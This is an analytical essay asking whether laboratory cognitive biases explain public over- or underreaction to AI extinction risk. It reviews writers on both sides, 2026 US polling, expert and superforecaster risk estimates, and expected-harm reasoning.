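# Do Laboratory Biases Explain Public Overreaction or Underreaction to AI Risk?

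## Who blames psychology for public views of AI risk, and what do they claim?

Public attitudes to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from indifference to fear of human extinction. Many of the psychologists, campaigners, policy analysts and AI researchers who have tried to explain these attitudes cite known errors in human judgment. Those who think the public is too frightened blame science-fiction films and the appeal of scary stories, while those who think it is too calm blame wishful thinking or the assumption that life will go on as it always has. Both kinds of explanation are *bias diagnoses*, which claim that people hold a view because of a named bias rather than because of reasons.

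Most of the dispute is about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Heads of AI companies and famous AI scientists signed it. Critics asked why the signatories were so alarmed, while supporters asked why other people weren't.

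### Where the biases come from

Both camps borrow from the heuristics and biases programme, a line of experiments in cognitive psychology that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in the 1970s. A *heuristic* is a quick method of judgment that usually gives a good enough answer. A *bias* is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard of correctness. The programme's central idea is that heuristics produce biases. For example, most people wrongly say that more English words start with R than have R as their third letter. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this mistake to memory, because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park". Judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind is called *availability*.

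In the best-known experiment of the heuristics-and-biases programme, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda as outspoken, bright and, as a student, deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. They asked 88 undergraduates to rank statements about her from most to least probable, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this ranking breaks the law of probability that P(A and B) never exceeds P(A). Psychologists call the error the *conjunction fallacy* and attribute it to *representativeness*, judging probability by resemblance to a typical case.

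The error rate depends on the setting. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) cites a replication in which the rate was 58%. It fell to 33% with mild incentives and to about 17% when participants could consult two others.

### Calm as the error

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on the dangers of advanced AI, was early in applying research on cognitive biases to global catastrophes. He wrote *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) mainly for people who estimate the chances of such disasters. He wanted every committee that assesses such a risk to include someone who knows how judgment goes wrong. He also took up a question people asked him about the public: if the risk is real, why aren't more people doing something about it?

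He lists several biases. The first is availability, which matters here because nobody can recall an extinction. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was after learning what happened, makes the past look orderly, so people expect few surprises from the future. *Overconfidence*, being more sure of one's answers than one's record justifies, makes people rule out too many possibilities. One form of it is the *planning fallacy*, underestimating how long a task will take. *Scope insensitivity* means valuing a good or harm almost the same however many people or things it affects, so a tenfold rise in the death toll barely increases people's concern. *Bystander apathy* means that people in a group are less likely to act in an emergency than people alone, partly because each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

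Some entries describe how people handle evidence. *Confirmation bias* is looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Disconfirmation bias* is scrutinizing unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence. *Anchoring* is keeping an estimate too close to the first number one saw, even an irrelevant one, and *contamination* is the wider tendency of irrelevant information to influence judgment. The *affect heuristic* is judging by a general good or bad feeling, so that news of a technology's benefits also makes it seem safer. Yudkowsky cites himself as an example, since he once expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it.

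Roy-Stang and Davies describe an experiment in which people chose between two bets. The first won if seven independent events, each with a 90% chance, all happened, which has a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The second won if at least one of seven independent events, each with a 10% chance, happened, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. People consistently preferred the first. Yudkowsky points out that extinction is an "at least one" event, because humanity could end in many different ways, and infers that people will underrate it. The related finding about Linda is a problem for people who tell frightening stories, because each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. Yudkowsky admits that he used to invent overly detailed scenarios, and he thinks elaborate reassurances have the same fault.

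He also complained that journalists cited *The Terminator* as though it were a historical case. He called this mistake *generalization from fictional evidence*, meaning the use of invented stories as examples when judging what will happen. He thought films could also mislead people into feeling calm, since in films someone usually saves the world.

All of this is extrapolated from experiments on birds, floods, juries and student theses. Yudkowsky says that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed when he wrote. He also warns readers not to use the catalogue of biases against their opponents.

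Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had a narrower target. Critch, in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, published an excerpt that he had cut from a 2018 draft of a research agenda on human survival and AI. It concerns the people who build AI systems, and the danger that they will deploy one they cannot control because they trusted their intuition. Critch knew that many bias experiments had failed when other laboratories repeated them, so he picked effects that he thought had held up. To scope insensitivity he added these:

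- *Illusion of control*: expecting more influence over an outcome than one has.
- *Escalation of commitment*: putting more into a failing course because one has already put so much in.
- *Mere-exposure effect*: coming to like a thing through repeated contact with it.
- *Optimism bias*: expecting better outcomes than the evidence supports, often for oneself compared with others.

He had wanted to include the list in the published agenda to argue for a proper science of AI safety. A prospective co-author said academic AI researchers knew too little cognitive science and asked him to remove the list, then left the project anyway.

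Critch concedes that scope insensitivity may lead people to overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it, which people who borrow from the excerpt could easily miss. He concentrates on underestimation because that error could kill everyone, and because in 2018 he saw no sign that exaggerated fear was holding back AI development. Those are reasons to worry more about underestimation, but they don't show that it is more common, least of all among the public, whom he was not discussing.

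PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* offers psychological explanations for why people resist warnings about AI risk. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and it invites readers of the page to join. It argues that understanding this resistance "can help us be more convincing, effective and empathetic". The leading explanation is *normalcy bias*, the tendency to disbelieve or play down warnings because life has so far gone on as usual. The page also cites *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of meeting information that clashes with one's beliefs, and *denial*, the refusal to accept a painful fact. Its other explanations are availability, the happy endings of fiction and scope insensitivity. To illustrate scope insensitivity, PauseAI argues that a 1% chance of eight billion deaths should count for as much as the certain death of 80 million.

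PauseAI applies the same psychological explanation to its critics, claiming that people call AI safety a cult, or a publicity stunt by AI companies, mainly because those ideas are more comforting than the truth. Its page also gives factual replies, namely that many of the scientists who warn about AI have nothing to gain and that the companies said almost nothing about the danger before May 2023. Without those replies, the psychological explanation would be unfalsifiable, because any disagreement would count as evidence for it. To its credit, PauseAI grants that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed, and it asks campaigners to be patient with people who bring this up.

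### Alarm as the error

The opposite charge, that people overreact to AI risk, became more prominent after 2023. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, use *technopanic* for "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. Under that definition, a response can be a technopanic without being wrong, and the three writers accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue soberly. They object to apocalyptic and quasi-religious language, with frequent references to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, that is followed by demands for sweeping controls.

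The paper's explanation relies on incentives and draws little on laboratory research. In this account, companies advertise the power of a product by calling it dangerous, and organisations that exist to prevent an AI catastrophe need people to believe one is possible. Editors publish what draws readers, and one at *The Guardian* said that a piece on the worst AI scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as a piece on the best. Films supply the imagery and make scenarios feel credible even when no one has argued for them. Nearly all the evidence comes from opinion columns, open letters and interviews, so it shows how prominent people talk. The paper calls it likely that this talk distorts public understanding, but does not measure the effect.

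Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say openly that their diagnosis has a policy aim. They fear that extreme rhetoric will push legislators into strict rules that "chill or cancel beneficial innovation", and they report that American states were considering nearly 600 AI bills by April 2024. That count covers AI bills on every subject, so it is weak evidence of fear of extinction. Two of the three hold policy posts, Adam Thierer at the R Street Institute and Taylor Barkley at the Abundance Institute, and R Street had already published Thierer's case against precautionary regulation. All three also point to interests on the other side, saying that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on training people to fight "rogue AI".

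James A. Lewis wrote *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, while directing its technology programme. He partly blames fear of AI on an "inherent bias in human cognition" by which a scary story finds a larger audience than a happy one, but he gives this bias no technical name and cites no experiment. Most of his account is historical. He argues that nuclear war was a real existential threat, and that the films that followed, from *The Day the Earth Stood Still* to *Dr. Strangelove*, taught audiences to expect catastrophe from uncontrolled science. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and lost wars then weakened confidence that anyone could manage change. He also blames the internet.

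Lewis's CSIS essay has a similar practical purpose to *The AI Technopanic*. He expects exaggerated fear to lead to regulation that slows economies and hurts the less well-off most. He first asserts that the warnings are wrong, citing failed predictions about famine and overpopulation, and then asks why people make such warnings. His psychological explanation assumes the warnings are wrong, so it gives readers who doubt that no reason to think AI is safe.

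In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, AI scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng asks why people who know the field as well as he does warn of scenarios he finds closer to science fiction than to science. He first points to incentives. Large companies gain if regulation burdens their open-source competitors, founders can impress investors, and warnings are an easy way to get attention. He then adds *commitment and consistency bias*, the felt obligation to stay in line with what one has said before. By his account, someone who is praised for a mild remark about danger can gradually become an alarmist. Ng says openly that he wants to protect open-source AI from regulation. He also says that anyone's motives are hard to guess and that he would rather argue about policies on their merits.

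Ng's explanation for why some experts keep sounding the alarm closely resembles escalation of commitment, in which people persist with something because they have already started it. Critch, citing research on software teams, feared that escalation of commitment might lead AI developers to keep building something dangerous.

### Biases that could push either way

Roy-Stang and Davies differ somewhat from these writers in that they do not assume the public errs in only one direction. They are cognitive scientists at Carleton University in Canada, and they declare no funding or competing interests. They set out to extend Yudkowsky's catalogue with newer research and with remedies. They are hardly neutral about whether the risk matters, since they worry that errors of judgment could undermine efforts to make AI safe.

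The way Roy-Stang and Davies chose their biases limits what their catalogue can prove. Researchers have named more than 200 behavioural biases, many of them overlapping, and there is no accepted classification. Roy-Stang and Davies therefore started from existing lists in papers on change management and project management, on the website of a consultancy called the Decision Lab, and in Yudkowsky's chapter. They selected biases by perceived relevance to the safety of advanced AI and dropped those where the evidence looked weak or they could think of no meaningful example, which left twenty headings. They therefore included a bias partly because a plausible story connected it to AI, and such stories are easy to write.

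Several of the additions turn up often in arguments about AI:

- *Illusory truth effect*: believing a statement because one has heard it many times.
- *Framing effect*: choosing differently when the same facts appear as gains or as losses.
- *Bandwagon effect*: adopting a view because it seems popular.
- *Priming*: the influence of earlier exposure on later thoughts, without awareness of it.
- *Ostrich effect*: avoiding bad news.
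- *Pessimism bias*: expecting worse outcomes than the evidence supports.

Knowing that people are prone to availability bias tells us little about whether they will overestimate or underestimate AI risk. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that someone who has just watched killer robots destroy the world in a film may think AI more dangerous, while someone who has just watched a film about benevolent machines may think it less so. Repeated headlines about doom could persuade people of doom, and repeated assurances from companies could persuade them that the products are safe. Having no memory of an extinction also makes people less worried. Predicting the overall effect on a population would require knowing what its members have watched, read and heard, and how much each exposure influences them, which Roy-Stang and Davies do not claim to know. They also leave open which way priming and the bandwagon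 effect push public views, and they decline to generalise about optimism and pessimism because they find so much variation between people and circumstances.

They propose several tests instead. One would ask people to rate the first and the latest things they heard about advanced AI, and see whether these predict their current attitudes better than what they heard in between. Another would show people headlines putting the risk of extinction at 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 and measure the change in sentiment on a seven-point scale. In a third, people would play a game alongside an AI that obeys them 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and then estimate how much control they had. To test for the bystander effect, they would survey people who put the chance of catastrophe this century above 5% and check whether those who think nobody else is acting are the least likely to act themselves. The paper is a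 literature review and reports no results from these studies.

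## What does the public think about AI risk?

In September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series for the same month, only 1% of respondents mentioned computers or technology when asked to name the country's biggest problem. Writers can cite the first figure as evidence of overreaction or the second as evidence of underreaction.

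Anyone who uses a bias to explain the public's reaction to AI risk therefore has to say which reaction they mean. There are at least five: general concern about AI, the probability people assign to a catastrophe, whether they name AI as a national problem without being prompted, support for regulation, and what they do about the risk themselves.

### General concern

Public concern about AI is high and has grown. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years after 2021, while concern among younger adults has kept climbing. Pew surveyed 3,488 members of a probability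 panel, which invites people at random, on 22–28 June.

"Daily life" could cover anything from a chatbot in a classroom to a lost job. Quinnipiac's question about AI threatening human survival is much closer to the dispute over existential risk. Its 73% combines the 38% of Americans who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all, so it would be equally accurate to report that 60% were less than very concerned.

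People worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reports that most people worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, and that even more worry that people will use it to harm others. An explanation that attributes public fear to films about robot uprisings would have to account for this order.

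People also vary widely around the average. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used a statistical method called latent class analysis to look for groups of people who gave similar answers to nine questions about AI risk. Among 5,255 Pew panel members, it found four groups, which it named Extreme Alarm (29.1%), Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) and AI Ambivalent (10.6%). The groups more concerned about AI also rated driving hazards in their community as more serious. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to general worldviews about danger, though a habit of giving strong answers to every question might produce a similar pattern. Either way, some of the concern about AI that pollsters record may not be specific to AI.

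### How the questions change the answers

Pew's respondents had to weigh concern against excitement, whereas Quinnipiac asked about the two separately in a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that 80% were at least somewhat concerned and 35% were excited. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people must have been both. Many such people would choose "equally" in Pew's poll, which could partly explain why the public appears far more frightened in Quinnipiac's. People who feel very little of either could also choose "equally".

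Excluding people without an opinion makes the public look more pessimistic about AI. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% expected more good than harm, and 13% gave no opinion. Excluding the last group raises the share expecting more harm to 61%. In Pew's survey, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 14% were not sure. Excluding those who were unsure raises the 71% to about 83%.

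Almost everyone answered the question about human survival. The four levels of concern add up to 98%, even though the subject is much harder than whether AI will be useful around the house. This is probably because "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer for someone who has never thought about the matter, since it doesn't commit them to a forecast or a policy.

Wording may have its largest effect on answers about whether to stop AI. CBS News reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely and that most want it to slow down. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The two polls were about a fortnight apart, too short a time for opinion to have changed that much. A temporary, conditional stop is easier to support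 than a complete one, and CBS News' respondents had also been thinking about competition with China, which most of them wanted the United States to win. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a third poll, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted that poll on 24–28 September, using a probability panel of 2,140 adults.

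Trends in poll results are safer to interpret than levels, provided the pollster keeps the wording fixed. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, then fell to 53% in September, a change well within the sampling error. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) complained of a lack of high-quality studies that repeat the same questions over time. For example, Quinnipiac's September release gives no earlier figure to compare with the 73% on its survival question.

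### What people mention unprompted

Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list of answers, and Gallup sorts the replies into categories afterwards. For the July 2026 round, Gallup (2026) interviewed a random sample of 1,200 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of four percentage points. No category is called AI, and the closest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", stayed at 1% or less every month from March to September. In September, 31% named an economic problem, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 10% named immigration.

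Some worry about AI was probably counted in other categories. A person afraid of losing work to a chatbot might answer "jobs", as 1% of people did in September. Another 5% gave non-economic answers that fit no other category. Even if all of those answers were about AI, the total would be only about 7%.

This low score doesn't show that people think the danger is small, because an open question measures what comes to mind ahead of everything else. In the same table, the category for the environment, pollution and climate change also stood at 1% in September, as did terrorism, and healthcare stood at 3%. Yet the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in a separate Gallup poll in October, reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). Few people think of healthcare first when asked an open question, but many call it important when asked about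 it directly. The same may be true of AI.

The concerns that AI competes with also vary by country. Gallup asked a similar open question of about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the economy came first in most countries, but politics came first in the United States and only eight others. Many Americans who are angry about politics would have to name AI instead before it registered in the American figures.

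### Support for regulation

Support for rules is even wider than concern. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% of Americans think it is very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and that 86% favour making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. The second result is more informative because the question included a drawback, though a vague one that falls on companies. Respondents did not have to say how much they would pay for the standards or which other laws they would give up to get them.

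Many different worries can lead to this kind of agreement. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise protecting American workers, and about the same share want it to prioritise keeping AI under human control, which large majorities of both parties favour. A person who has never heard of existential risk could support both, so the 86% figure does not measure fear of extinction, and people can call for regulation without panicking.

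Distrust helps to explain the demand. Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents in September had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The public may not expect much from the government either. In a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds doubted government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

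### Personal stakes and personal action

Far more people think AI will hurt workers in general than worry that it will hurt them personally. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults thought AI would reduce job opportunities, while 30% of employed people worried that it could make their own jobs obsolete. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports a similar Gallup figure of 27%, up seven points in a year.

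The two answers are compatible, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily show optimism bias. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everybody who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the workers who expected to keep theirs. The gap would show a bias only if people's forecasts for themselves added up to a better outcome than their forecast for the country, and the answers can't establish this because they aren't numerical.

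There is less evidence about behaviour than about beliefs. Yudkowsky asked in 2008 why more people weren't doing something about the risk, but most polling doesn't address that question. Dreksler and colleagues examined a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI and found that the vast majority dealt with what people know or think, rather than what they feel or do.

The behaviour that pollsters track suggests calm. By March 2026, 51% of Americans used AI to research topics, up from 37% a year earlier, and the share who had never used AI had fallen to 27%. Newsmax reports these figures alongside the 80% who were concerned, so many people must both use AI and worry about it. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since giving up a chatbot means losing something useful while barely changing the odds of a catastrophe. Only 21% trusted AI's answers most or almost all of the time, so trust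 doesn't explain most of this use.

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, looks more like alarm. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten American adults opposed one in their local area, and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). A Quinnipiac poll in March found 65% opposed. But Quinnipiac's respondents mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). People object to warehouses and motorways for similar reasons, and opposing a building in a poll takes less commitment than going to a planning meeting.

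### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

None of this measures how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% can both be very concerned. Probability estimates would be the most useful evidence for judging whether the public overestimates or underestimates the danger, but good ones are scarce. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was almost absent from the empirical ones.

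One recent survey did ask for a probability, but its respondents were the audience at a book talk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

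That 20-point rise is partly an effect of the answer sheet. Attendees ticked one of seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges. The median of 89 answers is the 45th, so it jumps 20 points when that answer moves into the next range up. The mean rose by only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

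The larger problem is that the audience was self-selected. About 180 people chose to attend a talk on a book with that title, and only 89 of them completed both surveys. Nearly half of the 89 said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or knew it at expert level, and just one had heard nothing. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the same statement. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024, so being at Harvard doesn't explain the 93%.

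Weighting couldn't make this audience representative of the country. Pollsters can correct for having too many graduates or too few young people because they know the right proportions from the census, but no census counts people who would go to a talk about human extinction. The phrase "nationally representative" needs care for the same reason. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, use it for a panel of 1,330 adults that matches the census on age, gender, education, region and race, but acknowledge that the panel isn't a probability sample. If people who enjoy online surveys feel differently about technology from people who don't, matching those five traits may not remove the difference.

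The Harvard survey is better evidence that opinions can change. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. But the survey had no comparison group, everyone answered again right after hearing the case for alarm, and some may have felt they ought to agree. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including the pressure to report a higher figure.

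The Harvard form took its probability question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience started at ten times the researchers' median. That audience wasn't the public, and the question was asked differently, so the gap doesn't show that the public is ten times as alarmed as the experts. The Harvard audience was told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably pushed estimates up. Researchers could also enter any number, while the Harvard audience chose from ranges. The lowest range, "under 5%", groups people who think the risk is 4% with those who think it is zero.

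### Other countries

Nearly all of these figures are American. Of the papers Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3% covered the United States, compared with 8.4% for China and 5.6% for India. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain, and they warn against applying American and British results elsewhere. A bias that all people share cannot by itself explain why one country is more worried than another, or why American concern rose 15 points in five years.

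## By what standard could the public's reaction be too strong or too weak?

Anyone who calls a reaction biased needs some idea of what the correct answer is. For many everyday dangers, researchers can look it up. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared people's beliefs about 41 causes of death with American mortality statistics. The participants, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, saw the causes in pairs and said which was more likely to kill a random American in the next year. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but most of the students chose tornadoes.

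In another of their experiments, students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. One group, given the number of road deaths as a guide, estimated an average of 379 deaths from botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, and 25,900 from heart disease. The official figures were 2 and 738,000. Those figures were also estimates, as Lichtenstein and colleagues acknowledge, but they didn't have to be exact to show errors that large. The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also seemed to overestimate dramatic deaths, such as those from tornadoes and murder, compared with quiet ones, such as those from diabetes.

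That last finding became famous, and other researchers could check it against mortality statistics. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the American data alongside a German and a Swiss study of the same causes of death. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated how common they were only in the American data. Together, the three studies gave moderate evidence against the effect. People's estimates matched the deaths they knew of in their own social circles more closely than the deaths in the news.

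No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no mortality statistics to compare with the public's estimates of the danger. The historical rate of zero is a poor guide to future risk, since the rate of nuclear accidents was also zero in 1930. Writers who want to say that the public overestimates or underestimates the danger therefore need another standard.

### Experts and forecasters

The obvious substitute is expert opinion. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean risk estimate was more than three times the median of 5%, so the standard depends heavily on which average is used. The survey put several versions of the question to 2,778 researchers, as Kestin and Soares note. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. A member of the public who says 10% is therefore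 at twice the researchers' median, but below their mean and in agreement with a large minority of the field.

Individual experts differ far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun. The list comes from secondary sources, including Wikipedia and PauseAI, and the people on it don't all mean the same thing by "doom".

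Another substitute is the judgment of *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and subject experts together in a tournament. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

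The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, and its latest results on catastrophe date from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate estimates of catastrophe risk for two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate is about five times higher in the rapid future.

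*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how widely informed people can disagree. In April and May 2023, the institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to work through their differences. The project defined existential catastrophe broadly, to include severe falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.

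| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Subject experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
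| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |

The last two figures differ by a factor of about 170. This gap is larger than usual because the institute chose those people for their disagreement, but even the tournament's two groups differed almost sixfold on AI.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 2%. That is about 17 times the sceptics' figure of 0.12% and a tenth of the concerned group's 20%, so the same person overreacts by one standard and underreacts by the other. Averaging the two figures doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on which mean is used. An estimate of 2% looks too low against the arithmetic mean, about 10%, but slightly too high against the geometric mean, about 1.5%, which forecasters often use for quantities that vary by large factors.

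Past accuracy doesn't identify the better group either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 tournament questions settled by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Since the 2026 panel expects rapid progress to increase the danger, people who underestimated progress may have underestimated the danger too. But predicting a model's score on a mathematics test is very different from predicting human extinction. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before one could kill a tenth of the population, and skill at predicting test scores is little help in judging whether they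 are right.

Collecting more expert opinions may not narrow the range much. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all subjects came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders, so the choice of experts matters a great deal.

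The experts' answers are a better standard for smaller disasters, on which they agree more closely. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If the public is making an error here, it is underestimating the danger, even though most people tell pollsters they are concerned about AI. The forecasters could still be wrong, but by the end of 2050 it will be clear whether such an event has happened.

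### Consistency

A person's estimates can also contradict each other, which we can check without knowing the future. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 can't exceed the chance of one by 2100, and the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI can't exceed the chance of one from any cause. A person's overall estimate must also equal the average of their estimates for each possible future, weighted by how likely they think each future is. Someone who gives 2% for slow progress, 10% for rapid progress and something in between for everything else must therefore give between 2% and 10% overall to be consistent.

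Researchers can also look for inconsistency by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as how a question is phrased. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed the public, and the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. These differ by a factor of 750,000, so at least one must be very far from the truth. Many people who think extinction is almost impossible probably write 1% or 5% when a form asks for a percentage, because those look like small numbers.

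This is strong evidence that people don't have a settled probability in mind, but it doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. A consistent person could believe either 0.12% or 20%, so consistency tests can expose unreliable judgment without showing whether the public is too frightened or too calm.

### Expected harm

Knowing the correct probability wouldn't settle how concerned people should be. People's beliefs are wrong when the probability they assign doesn't fit the evidence. Their feelings are wrong when their worry is out of proportion to what they believe and value, and their policy views are wrong when they support a measure whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits. People can make any of these errors without the others. For example, someone who greatly overestimates the danger may still support a sensible safety rule. Feelings are the hardest to judge, because no accepted scale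 converts probabilities into worry, and people may reasonably dread some deaths more than others.

A common way to judge how much concern a disaster warrants is to multiply its probability by the number of people it would kill. PauseAI's comparison multiplies a 1% chance of extinction by 8 billion people to get 80 million expected deaths. That is more than 100 times the yearly toll of heart disease in the American statistics that Lichtenstein and colleagues used. People can therefore be strongly concerned about extinction without thinking it likely, and the many Americans who tell pollsters they are concerned may not be overestimating the danger.

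Judging a policy also requires estimating how much it reduces the probability. Suppose that a restriction on AI would do as much harm as a million deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines. To offset that harm, it must reduce the chance of extinction by 1 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.0125 percentage points. That is an eightieth of the danger if the chance is 1%, and an eighth if the chance is 0.1%. If the chance is 0.01%, even removing the danger completely wouldn't prevent enough expected deaths to offset the harm. A tenfold disagreement between experts may therefore change the verdict on some policies but not others.

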